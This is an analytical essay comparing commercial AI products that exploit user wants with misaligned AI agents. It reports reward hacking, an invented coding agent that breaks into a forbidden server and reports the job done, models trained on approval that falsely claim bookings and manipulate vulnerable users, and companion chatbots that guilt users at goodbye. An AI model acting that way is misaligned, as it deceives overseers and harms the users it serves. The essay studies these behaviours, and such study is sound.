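# Commercial exploitation of human wants and misaligned AI agents: which threatens more harm?

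## The two threat models and what it means to rank them

Researchers who study harm from artificial intelligence disagree about where most of it will come from. Some focus on companies that sell AI products, which earn money when people click, subscribe and keep talking, and so build systems that get people to do those things whether or not they benefit. Others focus on the AI systems themselves, which now take on long tasks with little supervision and may pursue goals that nobody gave them and, in the worst case, escape human control. The two threats call for different research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts mental health and consumer protection under one heading, where its priorities include trials of a product's psychological effects. It puts loss of control under a separate heading, where it calls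 for tests that still work when an AI model can tell it is being tested.

A pair of invented cases shows the contrast. Suppose a company runs an AI companion, a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship with its user. The company earns more the longer people talk, so it tunes the chatbot to lengthen conversations. A lonely man uses it every evening. When he types that he is going to bed, the chatbot answers that it will miss him and asks one more question, and he stays another hour. He sleeps badly, and he stops ringing the friend he used to ring at that time. (Researchers have looked for this tactic in real products: *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.)

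An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and tells it to leave the customer database on another server alone. The tests would pass with a password stored on that server. The agent finds a security flaw in the server, breaks in, copies the password and reports that the job is done.

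The chatbot did what its operator, the company that deploys it, had rewarded, and the user was worse off. The agent did something that the engineer using it had forbidden and that neither its developer nor its operator had asked for. Neither story involves a disaster. The dispute is about what happens when the bedtime conversation is repeated across a very large population, or when the agent is too capable for anyone to stop.

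### What a threat model has to contain

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where it means an account of how an attacker could get into a system. In AI safety, it more broadly means an account of how a harm comes about, including its source, the steps that lead to it and the people it hurts. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments that misaligned AI could end in catastrophe, divides such an account into a development model, which describes how someone builds the system, and a risk model, which describes how the system then causes harm. The survey criticizes one well-known argument for lacking a development model, because it is hard to judge how likely a dangerous system is, or what research would help, without knowing how it would come to exist.

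Both threat models can meet that standard. In the commercial model, a company picks a measure of success that it can turn into revenue and trains a product to raise it, and the product learns behaviour that raises the measure but harms the user. In the misaligned-agent model, a developer trains an agent to complete tasks, the training leaves it with goals or methods that nobody intended, and the agent acts on them where it can do damage. The two threats develop in largely similar ways, since both depend on training by reward.

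### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first and refine it afterwards. Much of the refining is reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs gets a score and the training software shifts the model towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model, the reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. For code, the score can come from automatic tests. A company that offers AI companions can base the score on how many minutes users spend in conversation.

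All of these are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for what the developer actually wants from an output and r̃ for the score. Training acts only on r̃. They call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap, and they speak of reward hacking when optimization moves a model towards outputs that maximize r̃ while making r* worse. Standard training from human feedback includes a brake. It maximizes

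average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the price of moving. The brake matters because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable far away from them.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

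*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A system can give three answers to a question, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Each answer's score is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, which C has in abundance. A scores 0.62, B 0.48 and C 0.64. Before any optimization, the system gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Anyone checking the score at this point would be fairly happy with it, since A beats B and C rarely appears.

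Suppose the system now draws several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. Working the example's numbers through gives this:

| Answers drawn | Average score (the proxy) | Average acceptability (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Four draws improve the result because they mostly eliminate B, but a hundred draws mostly produce C. A system that optimizes without limit always produces C, with the highest possible score and the lowest possible acceptability. The score rises with each row of the table, so somebody watching only the score would see steady progress.

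Real reward models can behave similarly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the learned reward may keep rising while true preference levels off or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal is extreme, with rare, very large errors producing the strong form.

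A proxy can also fail in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* lists four, from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the companion can illustrate each. Minutes of conversation track enjoyment only loosely, so the longest conversations are partly the product of luck and habit (regressional). The relation may change altogether at the extremes, since people who talk for six hours a night are not six times as happy (extremal). Contented users may talk longer even if talking longer doesn't make anyone content (causal). And once someone with other aims knows that minutes count, they can supply them without the contentment (adversarial). *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, often with little warning.

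Wang and colleagues classify flattery by chatbots and the rewriting of tests by coding agents as different ways to exploit the same gap. They are right about the mechanics, but with the companion chatbot, unlike the coding agent, whether the training went wrong depends on whose goal it was supposed to serve. Minutes of conversation are a poor proxy for the lonely man's welfare but quite a good one for the company's revenue.

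### Aligned with whom?

An AI system is usually called aligned when it does what people want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, object that this doesn't specify which people. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues the goals of its operator (a term that also covers whoever created it), from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

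In Korinek and Balwit's best example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network. The system works, but it also increases political polarization. If Mark learns of this and carries on, they count it as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it and harmed other people. If Mark is dismayed, they count it as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it caused a side effect he did not want. The two cases differ only in Mark's attitude. Real companies contain many people with different attitudes, so outsiders will often struggle to tell which kind of failure they are looking at.

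The user should be considered separately from the operator and society at large. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes misalignment as one party gaining at another's expense, where the parties are the AI agent, the developer, the user and society. In those terms, the companion favours its developer over its user. The coding agent serves nobody properly, since it leaves the operator with a security breach, the engineer with a repair that cannot be kept, and the customers in the database without protection they never agreed to give up.

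A technical method that made AI systems do exactly what their operators want would prevent the break-in, but it would leave the bedtime conversation unchanged or make it longer.

A defender of the companion company can reply that the man chose to keep talking, so nobody imposed anything on him. That reply is strong if we judge by what he wants, meaning what he chooses in the moment, but much weaker if we judge by what he needs, meaning what makes his life go well or what he would endorse on reflection. The case for calling such products exploitative depends on this distinction between wants and needs.

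### Neither misuse nor plain error

Misuse and error are two related kinds of harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt someone, as when a fraudster runs a companion chatbot to steal a widow's savings. Error is harm caused by a mistake, as when the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine because its information is wrong.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user directs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, in a very broad sense of "knowingly". In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems, where fixing any single one would not have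 prevented the harm. The coding agent's break-in only narrowly fits misalignment. It might count as a mistake if the engineer's instruction had never reached the agent, and it would be misuse if the engineer had quietly hoped for a break-in.

The companion chatbot does not fit well into any of these areas. Its user is not an adversary, its developer got what it wanted, and the chatbot made no mistake. Structural risk comes closest, although a different setting on this one product would have been enough to prevent the harm to this man. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything.

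*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the term "misuse" for people who intentionally deploy AI to cause harm. The companion doesn't clearly fit that definition, because the company intends to earn revenue and the harm is a by-product. That distinction is weaker once the company has read its own research on sleepless users and changed nothing. But the company still differs from the fraudster, who would have no business without the harm.

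How harms are classified determines which ones are counted together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discuss companion apps under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy, and loss of control under malfunctions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) instead classifies records of AI incidents by whether the harm arose from a use in line with the system's evident purpose. That category includes harm from errors and from design. Both invented cases would fall into it, since the man was using a companion for company and the engineer was using a coding agent to fix code. Statistics based on that distinction alone could show how much harm comes from ordinary use, but not how much belongs to each threat model.

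Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a range from ordinary errors, through strategic behaviour such as breaking one instruction to satisfy another, to lasting objectives incompatible with human control. The coding agent belongs in the middle because it broke into the server to get past an obstacle to its task, which required no hidden ambition.

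### What "worse" can mean

People who argue over which threat is worse are often answering different questions. One is which threat does more harm now. This is the easiest version to answer, because it can draw on records of deaths, illness, lost money and lost sleep. It still requires judgment about causes: the man in the example was lonely before he downloaded the app, so someone has to decide how much of his trouble the app caused. It also ignores any danger from systems that do not exist yet.

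Another question is which threat has the greater expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over a stated period. Bengio and colleagues define risk similarly in the safety report, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The full calculation raises other problems, but invented numbers show how much the answer can differ from the record of present harm. Suppose one threat is certain to kill 10,000 people over a decade, while the other has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million and otherwise kills nobody. The uncertain threat has an expected toll of 100,000, ten times that of the certain one, even though it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of causing no deaths that decade. If its probability were one in 100,000, its expected toll would be 1,000 and the ranking would reverse. The ranking can therefore depend on the probability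 of an event that has never happened, which nobody can read off past data.

A third question is which threat has the worst possible outcome, regardless of probability. This question appeals to people who think some losses, such as human extinction, differ in kind from all others because nobody would be left to recover from them. But people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost any technology, so the comparison needs a minimum standard of plausibility, and people can then disagree about where to set it. Commercial exploitation may also have a catastrophic version. Some researchers think people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state through ordinary commercial decisions, without any AI system seizing power.

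None of these answers settles where a funder, a researcher or a government should put additional effort. That also depends on tractability, or how much of the problem a given amount of work would remove, and neglectedness, or how little work is already being done. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan partly because an AI developer can do little about them alone, since they often require new norms or institutions. Commercial exploitation is partly a problem of this kind. One company can retune its chatbot, but if its users then leave for a rival that did not, they will still be harmed. A developer can work on misaligned agents within its own laboratory, though there is no guarantee that the technical problem has a solution. Someone could therefore consistently believe that one threat is much larger and spend the next year working on the other.

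## Wants, needs and what counts as exploitation

The lonely man wanted another hour with the chatbot. Whether the company exploited him depends on how that hour affected his needs. Needs here include sleep, friendship and spending time as one intended, as well as food and shelter. Wants and needs often coincide, as when a thirsty person buys water.

A seller exploits a person's wants when it acts on them in a way that raises its own measure of success but leaves the person's needs worse served. The seller doesn't have to intend the harm but does have to gain from it, so a chatbot's mistake about a dose of medicine isn't exploitation. The most useful baseline for "worse served" is the same product without the tactic. For the man, that is a companion that lets him go to bed, rather than no companion at all. People who argue about technology often switch between these baselines, defending a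 particular feature by pointing out that the product as a whole is useful.

### Three accounts of need

On a wellbeing account, a need is whatever makes a person's life go well, whether or not they have noticed it. Some versions define wellbeing in terms of capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. This account works well for slow losses. The man may never decide to give up his friend, or notice that he has, but he is worse off without him. The account's weakness is that somebody has to say what belongs to a good life, and people live well in very different ways.

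Under reflective endorsement, the person makes that judgment. A need is what they would choose for themselves in a calm moment, knowing the relevant facts. If the man says every morning that he wishes he had gone to bed at eleven, nobody else has to judge the value of sleep. But it is hard to say which moments count as calm, or how much a person has to know. The product can also change what a person endorses on reflection. After two years of nightly conversation, the man might sincerely say that he does not need friends.

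*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called thick models of value. It begins with how institutions lose information about what people care about. For example, a user looks for meaningful connection. The recommender system, the software that picks what to show, records this as engagement, measured in clicks and time. The company adds up the engagement and reports daily active users, and the market prices the resulting quarterly revenue. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* adds that oversight bodies end up with takedown requests and compliance reports. Each step repeats the proxy gap, and the final figures don't show whether the user found meaningful connection.

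Edelman and colleagues partly blame the habit of representing a person's values as a ranking of options. A ranking leaves out the person's reasons, so it doesn't distinguish working late out of ambition from working late under pressure, or interest from addiction. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction or by correcting preferences for bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that these fixes require a judgment about which choices are authentic, which can't be derived from the ranking itself. Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem either. An AI system told to "be helpful" still has to work out whether helping a student means giving them the answers to a take-home exam.

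A thick model sets conditions on what can count as a value. It might admit only things that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth, since wealth is a means to something else. It might require that people use the value to justify what they do, or that the value hold up across many situations. It might also require that a new value improve on the old one, for instance by correcting something the old one overlooked. This last condition matters for the man who says he has no use for friends. A wellbeing theorist would worry about him, and a believer in reflective endorsement might have to take him at his word. Under a thick model, the judgment depends on how he came to think so. His values changed if he thought hard about what his friendships had given him, but they probably eroded if he drifted into this view a little each night.

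This seems the right question, but nobody yet has a dependable way to answer it for millions of users. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The conditions are also less neutral than they may look, because somebody has to choose them, and a man who has built a business from nothing may not accept that wealth was only ever a means. Reflective endorsement has a practical advantage over both rivals for measuring harm, because an experimenter can ask people to choose in advance and then watch what they do.

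### Wanting without liking

Behaviour can be a poor guide even to pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a theory that separates "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. According to the theory, brain systems that use dopamine produce wanting but not liking. Drugs make those systems more sensitive for a long time in some people, who then crave the drugs more without enjoying them more.

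*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes wanting in the ordinary sense, which covers desires with a goal that a person could state, such as becoming a nurse, from "wanting" in quotation marks, which is an urge that cues set off. A want, as defined above, can be either. Sellers have much more scope to manufacture the second kind, such as the urge to reach for a phone because it buzzed, than the first, such as wanting a chatbot to explain a tax bill.

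The theory doesn't justify assuming that heavy users of an app get no pleasure from it. Wanting and liking generally rise and fall together, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, and addiction is the most prominent exception. Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs, and they say only that it may play a role in behavioural addictions. Liking something is also different from needing it, since the man could enjoy every minute of the conversation and still lose sleep and lose his friend.

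### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how a platform can harm people by giving them more of what they consume. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

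Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that each item is worth 0.8 to the reflective self but takes time that would have been worth 1.0 elsewhere, so each item leaves the user 0.2 worse off. The user always sees one item and continues after each with probability p, so the average session is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items. At p = 0.5, the average session is 2 items and the loss is 0.4. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.95, the average session rises to 20 items and the loss to 4. Both engagement and loss have risen tenfold, but the platform can observe only engagement.

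This version assumes that the session has already begun, perhaps because the user opened the app to answer a message. In the full model the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it would refuse a session that it expected to lose by. The full model therefore starts each session with a worthwhile stretch. Write v for the average value of an item, W for the value of the time elsewhere, and q for the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. The worthwhile stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After it, the user is stuck until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W. This gives

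expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, again invented, the formulas produce these results:

| Content | p | q | Average session (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
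| Of more lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains 10 in one and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. If the platform increases moreishness further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

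The company in this model tries to make its users happy but harms them because it assumes their behaviour reveals their preferences. A company that earns money from engagement makes the same mistake and has less reason to correct it. Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, some increase in p can leave users better off, although the setting that maximises engagement still leaves them with nothing.

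### The objection from paternalism

A critic will dispute the model's assumption that the reflective self is the real one. Economists who rely on revealed preference hold that people's choices are the best evidence of what benefits them. The man could have rung his friend but chose to talk to the chatbot. Anyone who says he needed something else knows less about his life than he does, and may just dislike the way he spends his evenings. Acting on that judgment would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for their own good.

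This is a serious objection to any account of wellbeing that outsiders apply from a list. It is much weaker if users choose to restrict their own use when given the means.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which in most cases they couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Across the whole group, use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People whose ordinary use already matched their preferences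 would have little reason to pay for this.

A second random assignment tested for habit. Some participants were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model, which implies that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

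The critic can still ask why a person's decision on Sunday to set a limit should count for more than their wish on Monday to keep scrolling. The design provides a partial answer. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so anyone who found theirs too strict could loosen it with a day's wait. Most people kept their limits anyway, so their preference for less was at least stable, even if people may not always be wiser when they plan ahead.

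The critic is right about many users, though. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, reports that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The harm also looks modest. The payments improved an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), mainly through better concentration, with no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is less than 30 cents an hour.

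Across 254 million American users, the loss still comes to about $20.3 billion a year. The paper compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, and notes that people can overuse a product and still gain from it. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

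Estimates of a platform's value usually rest on what one person would accept to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison if a platform makes life worse for people who are not on it. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers could determine real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly. The average prices among current users were:

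| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, while researchers also pay other participants to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students on campus together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The sign changes in the last row because the average student wanted compensation for leaving alone but would have paid for everyone to leave together. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform in this sense. The value stayed positive when Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same test on map apps, so students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology. Users who would rather see a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

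These results have weaknesses. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at about 45%. The measures are also not fully consistent. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 33% of TikTok users say they would prefer a world without TikTok, well below the 60% who put a negative value on it in the experiment. The experiment concerned a month without TikTok on one campus rather than a world without it, which may explain part of the gap.

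A student in this trap may have perfect self-control. Staying on the platform is sensible as long as everyone else stays, so a tool for setting limits wouldn't help. Revealed preference fails here for a different reason than in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The student's choice does reveal the best available option, but the platform's popularity has made leaving worse.

Both experiments show that wants and needs can diverge by the user's own standards. They didn't vary the design of a platform, so they don't show that a company caused the divergence. People also report eating too much unhealthy food and exercising too little. The gap counts as exploitation only if it can be connected to something the seller did, such as adding a feature that raises moreishness or makes staying away more painful.

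### Hard cases

Suppose a user of a companion chatbot correctly says that it makes him feel less lonely. He is better off than he would be without a companion, but he may be worse off than he would be with one that didn't plead with him to stay at bedtime, in which case the company both helps and exploits him. Anyone adding up the harm then has to decide whether to count the lost sleep on its own or subtract it from the relief. He may also like being asked to stay, and may want to keep the feature even if someone offered to remove it. The company could find out cheaply by asking him in the morning whether the chatbot should try to keep him talking that night.

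A useful product can also be habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues stress that habit alone need not make anyone worse off, because it may reflect learning or an investment with later benefits. They distinguish features that people would choose in advance from features that people use in the moment but would rather not have. For example, a language app might count unbroken days of practice. For a learner who wants help to practise daily, the counter serves a need. Eight months later, she may be repeating the easiest lesson at midnight to protect the count, learning nothing and wishing the counter gone. The same counter now gives the company a daily user while wasting her time. To judge the counter, a regulator would have to know how many users are in each position, and couldn't learn this from session lengths alone.

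Advertising acts on wants openly, and sometimes creates them. An advertisement that tells a man with failing hearing that his insurance covers a hearing aid increases the seller's sales and leaves the man better off, so it isn't exploitation, however much the seller profits. But even an accurate advertisement can be exploitative. Suppose a bookmaker shows correct odds to a customer who asked a week earlier to be kept from betting. The bookmaker is then using a want that the customer has tried to stop himself from acting on.

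## How commercial AI systems come to exploit wants, and the evidence of harm

The bookmaker knew that its customer had asked for help, but training can lead a company's chatbot to exploit a want that nobody at the company has noticed.

The usual argument is that a company whose revenue depends on how much people use its product will track use, along with signs of approval such as a thumbs-up. It trains new versions on those measures or uses them to choose between versions. Flattery, affection and pleas for the user to stay can all raise the measures, so later versions produce more of them. Each step is true of only some companies.

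### From revenue to behaviour

Companion apps fit the revenue step best. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors. An app that shows advertisements can earn more the longer people use it. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, according to research cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

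A flat subscription changes the incentive because the company pays for the computing power behind each reply but earns nothing extra from it. A subscriber who uses the chatbot heavily is therefore less profitable that month than one who asks two questions and renews. Similarly, a business that pays for working code has no reason to pay more for an assistant that flatters its engineers. But subscriptions still reward attachment, since a user who would miss the chatbot is less likely to cancel. The distinction between subscription-funded and ad-funded companies is also becoming less clear. In January 2026 OpenAI, which had relied mainly on subscriptions, said it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States.

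*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbot providers often say they don't optimize for time spent. Even if this is true, it may not help much, because if people approve of the behaviour that keeps them talking, a company can reward that behaviour without measuring time spent.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model only on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, other language models gave the conversations a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on the results.

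Within a few rounds, the model learned to do things its safety training had discouraged. Playing a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Playing a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it told users their tickets were booked. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give lower ratings to replies that admitted it.

In another version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from hints in their background, such as signs that they were easily led, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A company reading 100 random conversations would expect only about two to involve a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the model did better on safety tests but was almost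 as manipulative as before. Filtering out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

The users in this experiment were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. They also wrote the hints about gullibility into the users' backgrounds. The result shows that training a model on user approval can teach it manipulation when nothing else restrains it. Commercial developers combine several reward signals, which usually provide some restraint.

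*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined one such signal, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgment, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. If the score had favoured such answers, they would have become more common, as answer C did in the worked example of Goodhart's law. Training on this score alone would probably not teach a chatbot to take over people's decisions, but it wouldn't stop one that already did.

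### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

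OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explains that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users liked the new version in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to different versions. Those results persuaded OpenAI to launch it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

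This is strong evidence that approval can push a commercial model towards flattery, since OpenAI, which trained the model, admits it. It is weaker evidence about the role of money, because OpenAI calls the behaviour unintended and nothing in its account suggests that anybody chose flattery to raise revenue. Exploitation doesn't require that intent, but OpenAI also gained little from a product it had to withdraw within days.

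The episode also shows reputation working as a check, since the company backed down after users complained about the flattery. But the flattery was blatant. An only slightly too agreeable version would have drawn fewer complaints, and people might have preferred it.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. At a setting of +1, the chatbot joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the chatbot at one of five settings for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

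The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version (above zero) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (below zero).

| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
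| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | no clear difference |
| Social health after a month | no clear difference |

The points are on 100-point scales. A one-session A/B test would have recorded the 11-point advantage and missed most of the decline. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people keep liking a warm chatbot.

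Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a split between liking and wanting, similar to the one Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot but came to like it less. The trial's results imply one additional person with this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional matters rather than politics, they imply one additional person for every 11.

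"Wanting" overstates what the trial measured, though. Sadness at the end of a conversation isn't a craving, and it rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Nobody diagnosed them with a dependency.

The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to use their phones less. But everyone in the trial followed the same schedule of short conversations, so it would miss most of any harm that warm chatbots do by keeping people up late or away from their friends. Kirk and colleagues therefore show that warmth can increase attachment and demand without improving health, but not that it leaves people worse off.

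The trial also gives a reason to doubt that reputation will protect users. People found the warmest setting off-putting, but appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about +0.5. If users reject only excessive warmth, competition will push companies back from the extreme to the setting at which people become most attached. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at +0.28, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased across 100 models released since 2023.

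### What happens at goodbye

Of the three behaviours in the usual argument, prolonging is the easiest to test, because many people say goodbye to chatbots before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and checked whether the reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss.

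On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies did, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. None of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, did. Flourish is designed for mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

That contrast fits the commercial explanation, but it rests on a single app. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but among the five apps that used the tactic, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest.

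A follow-up experiment tested whether the tactic works. After talking to a companion for 15 minutes, 1,161 people sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep talking.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| The companion says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
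| The companion complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| The companion demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| The companion pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| The companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

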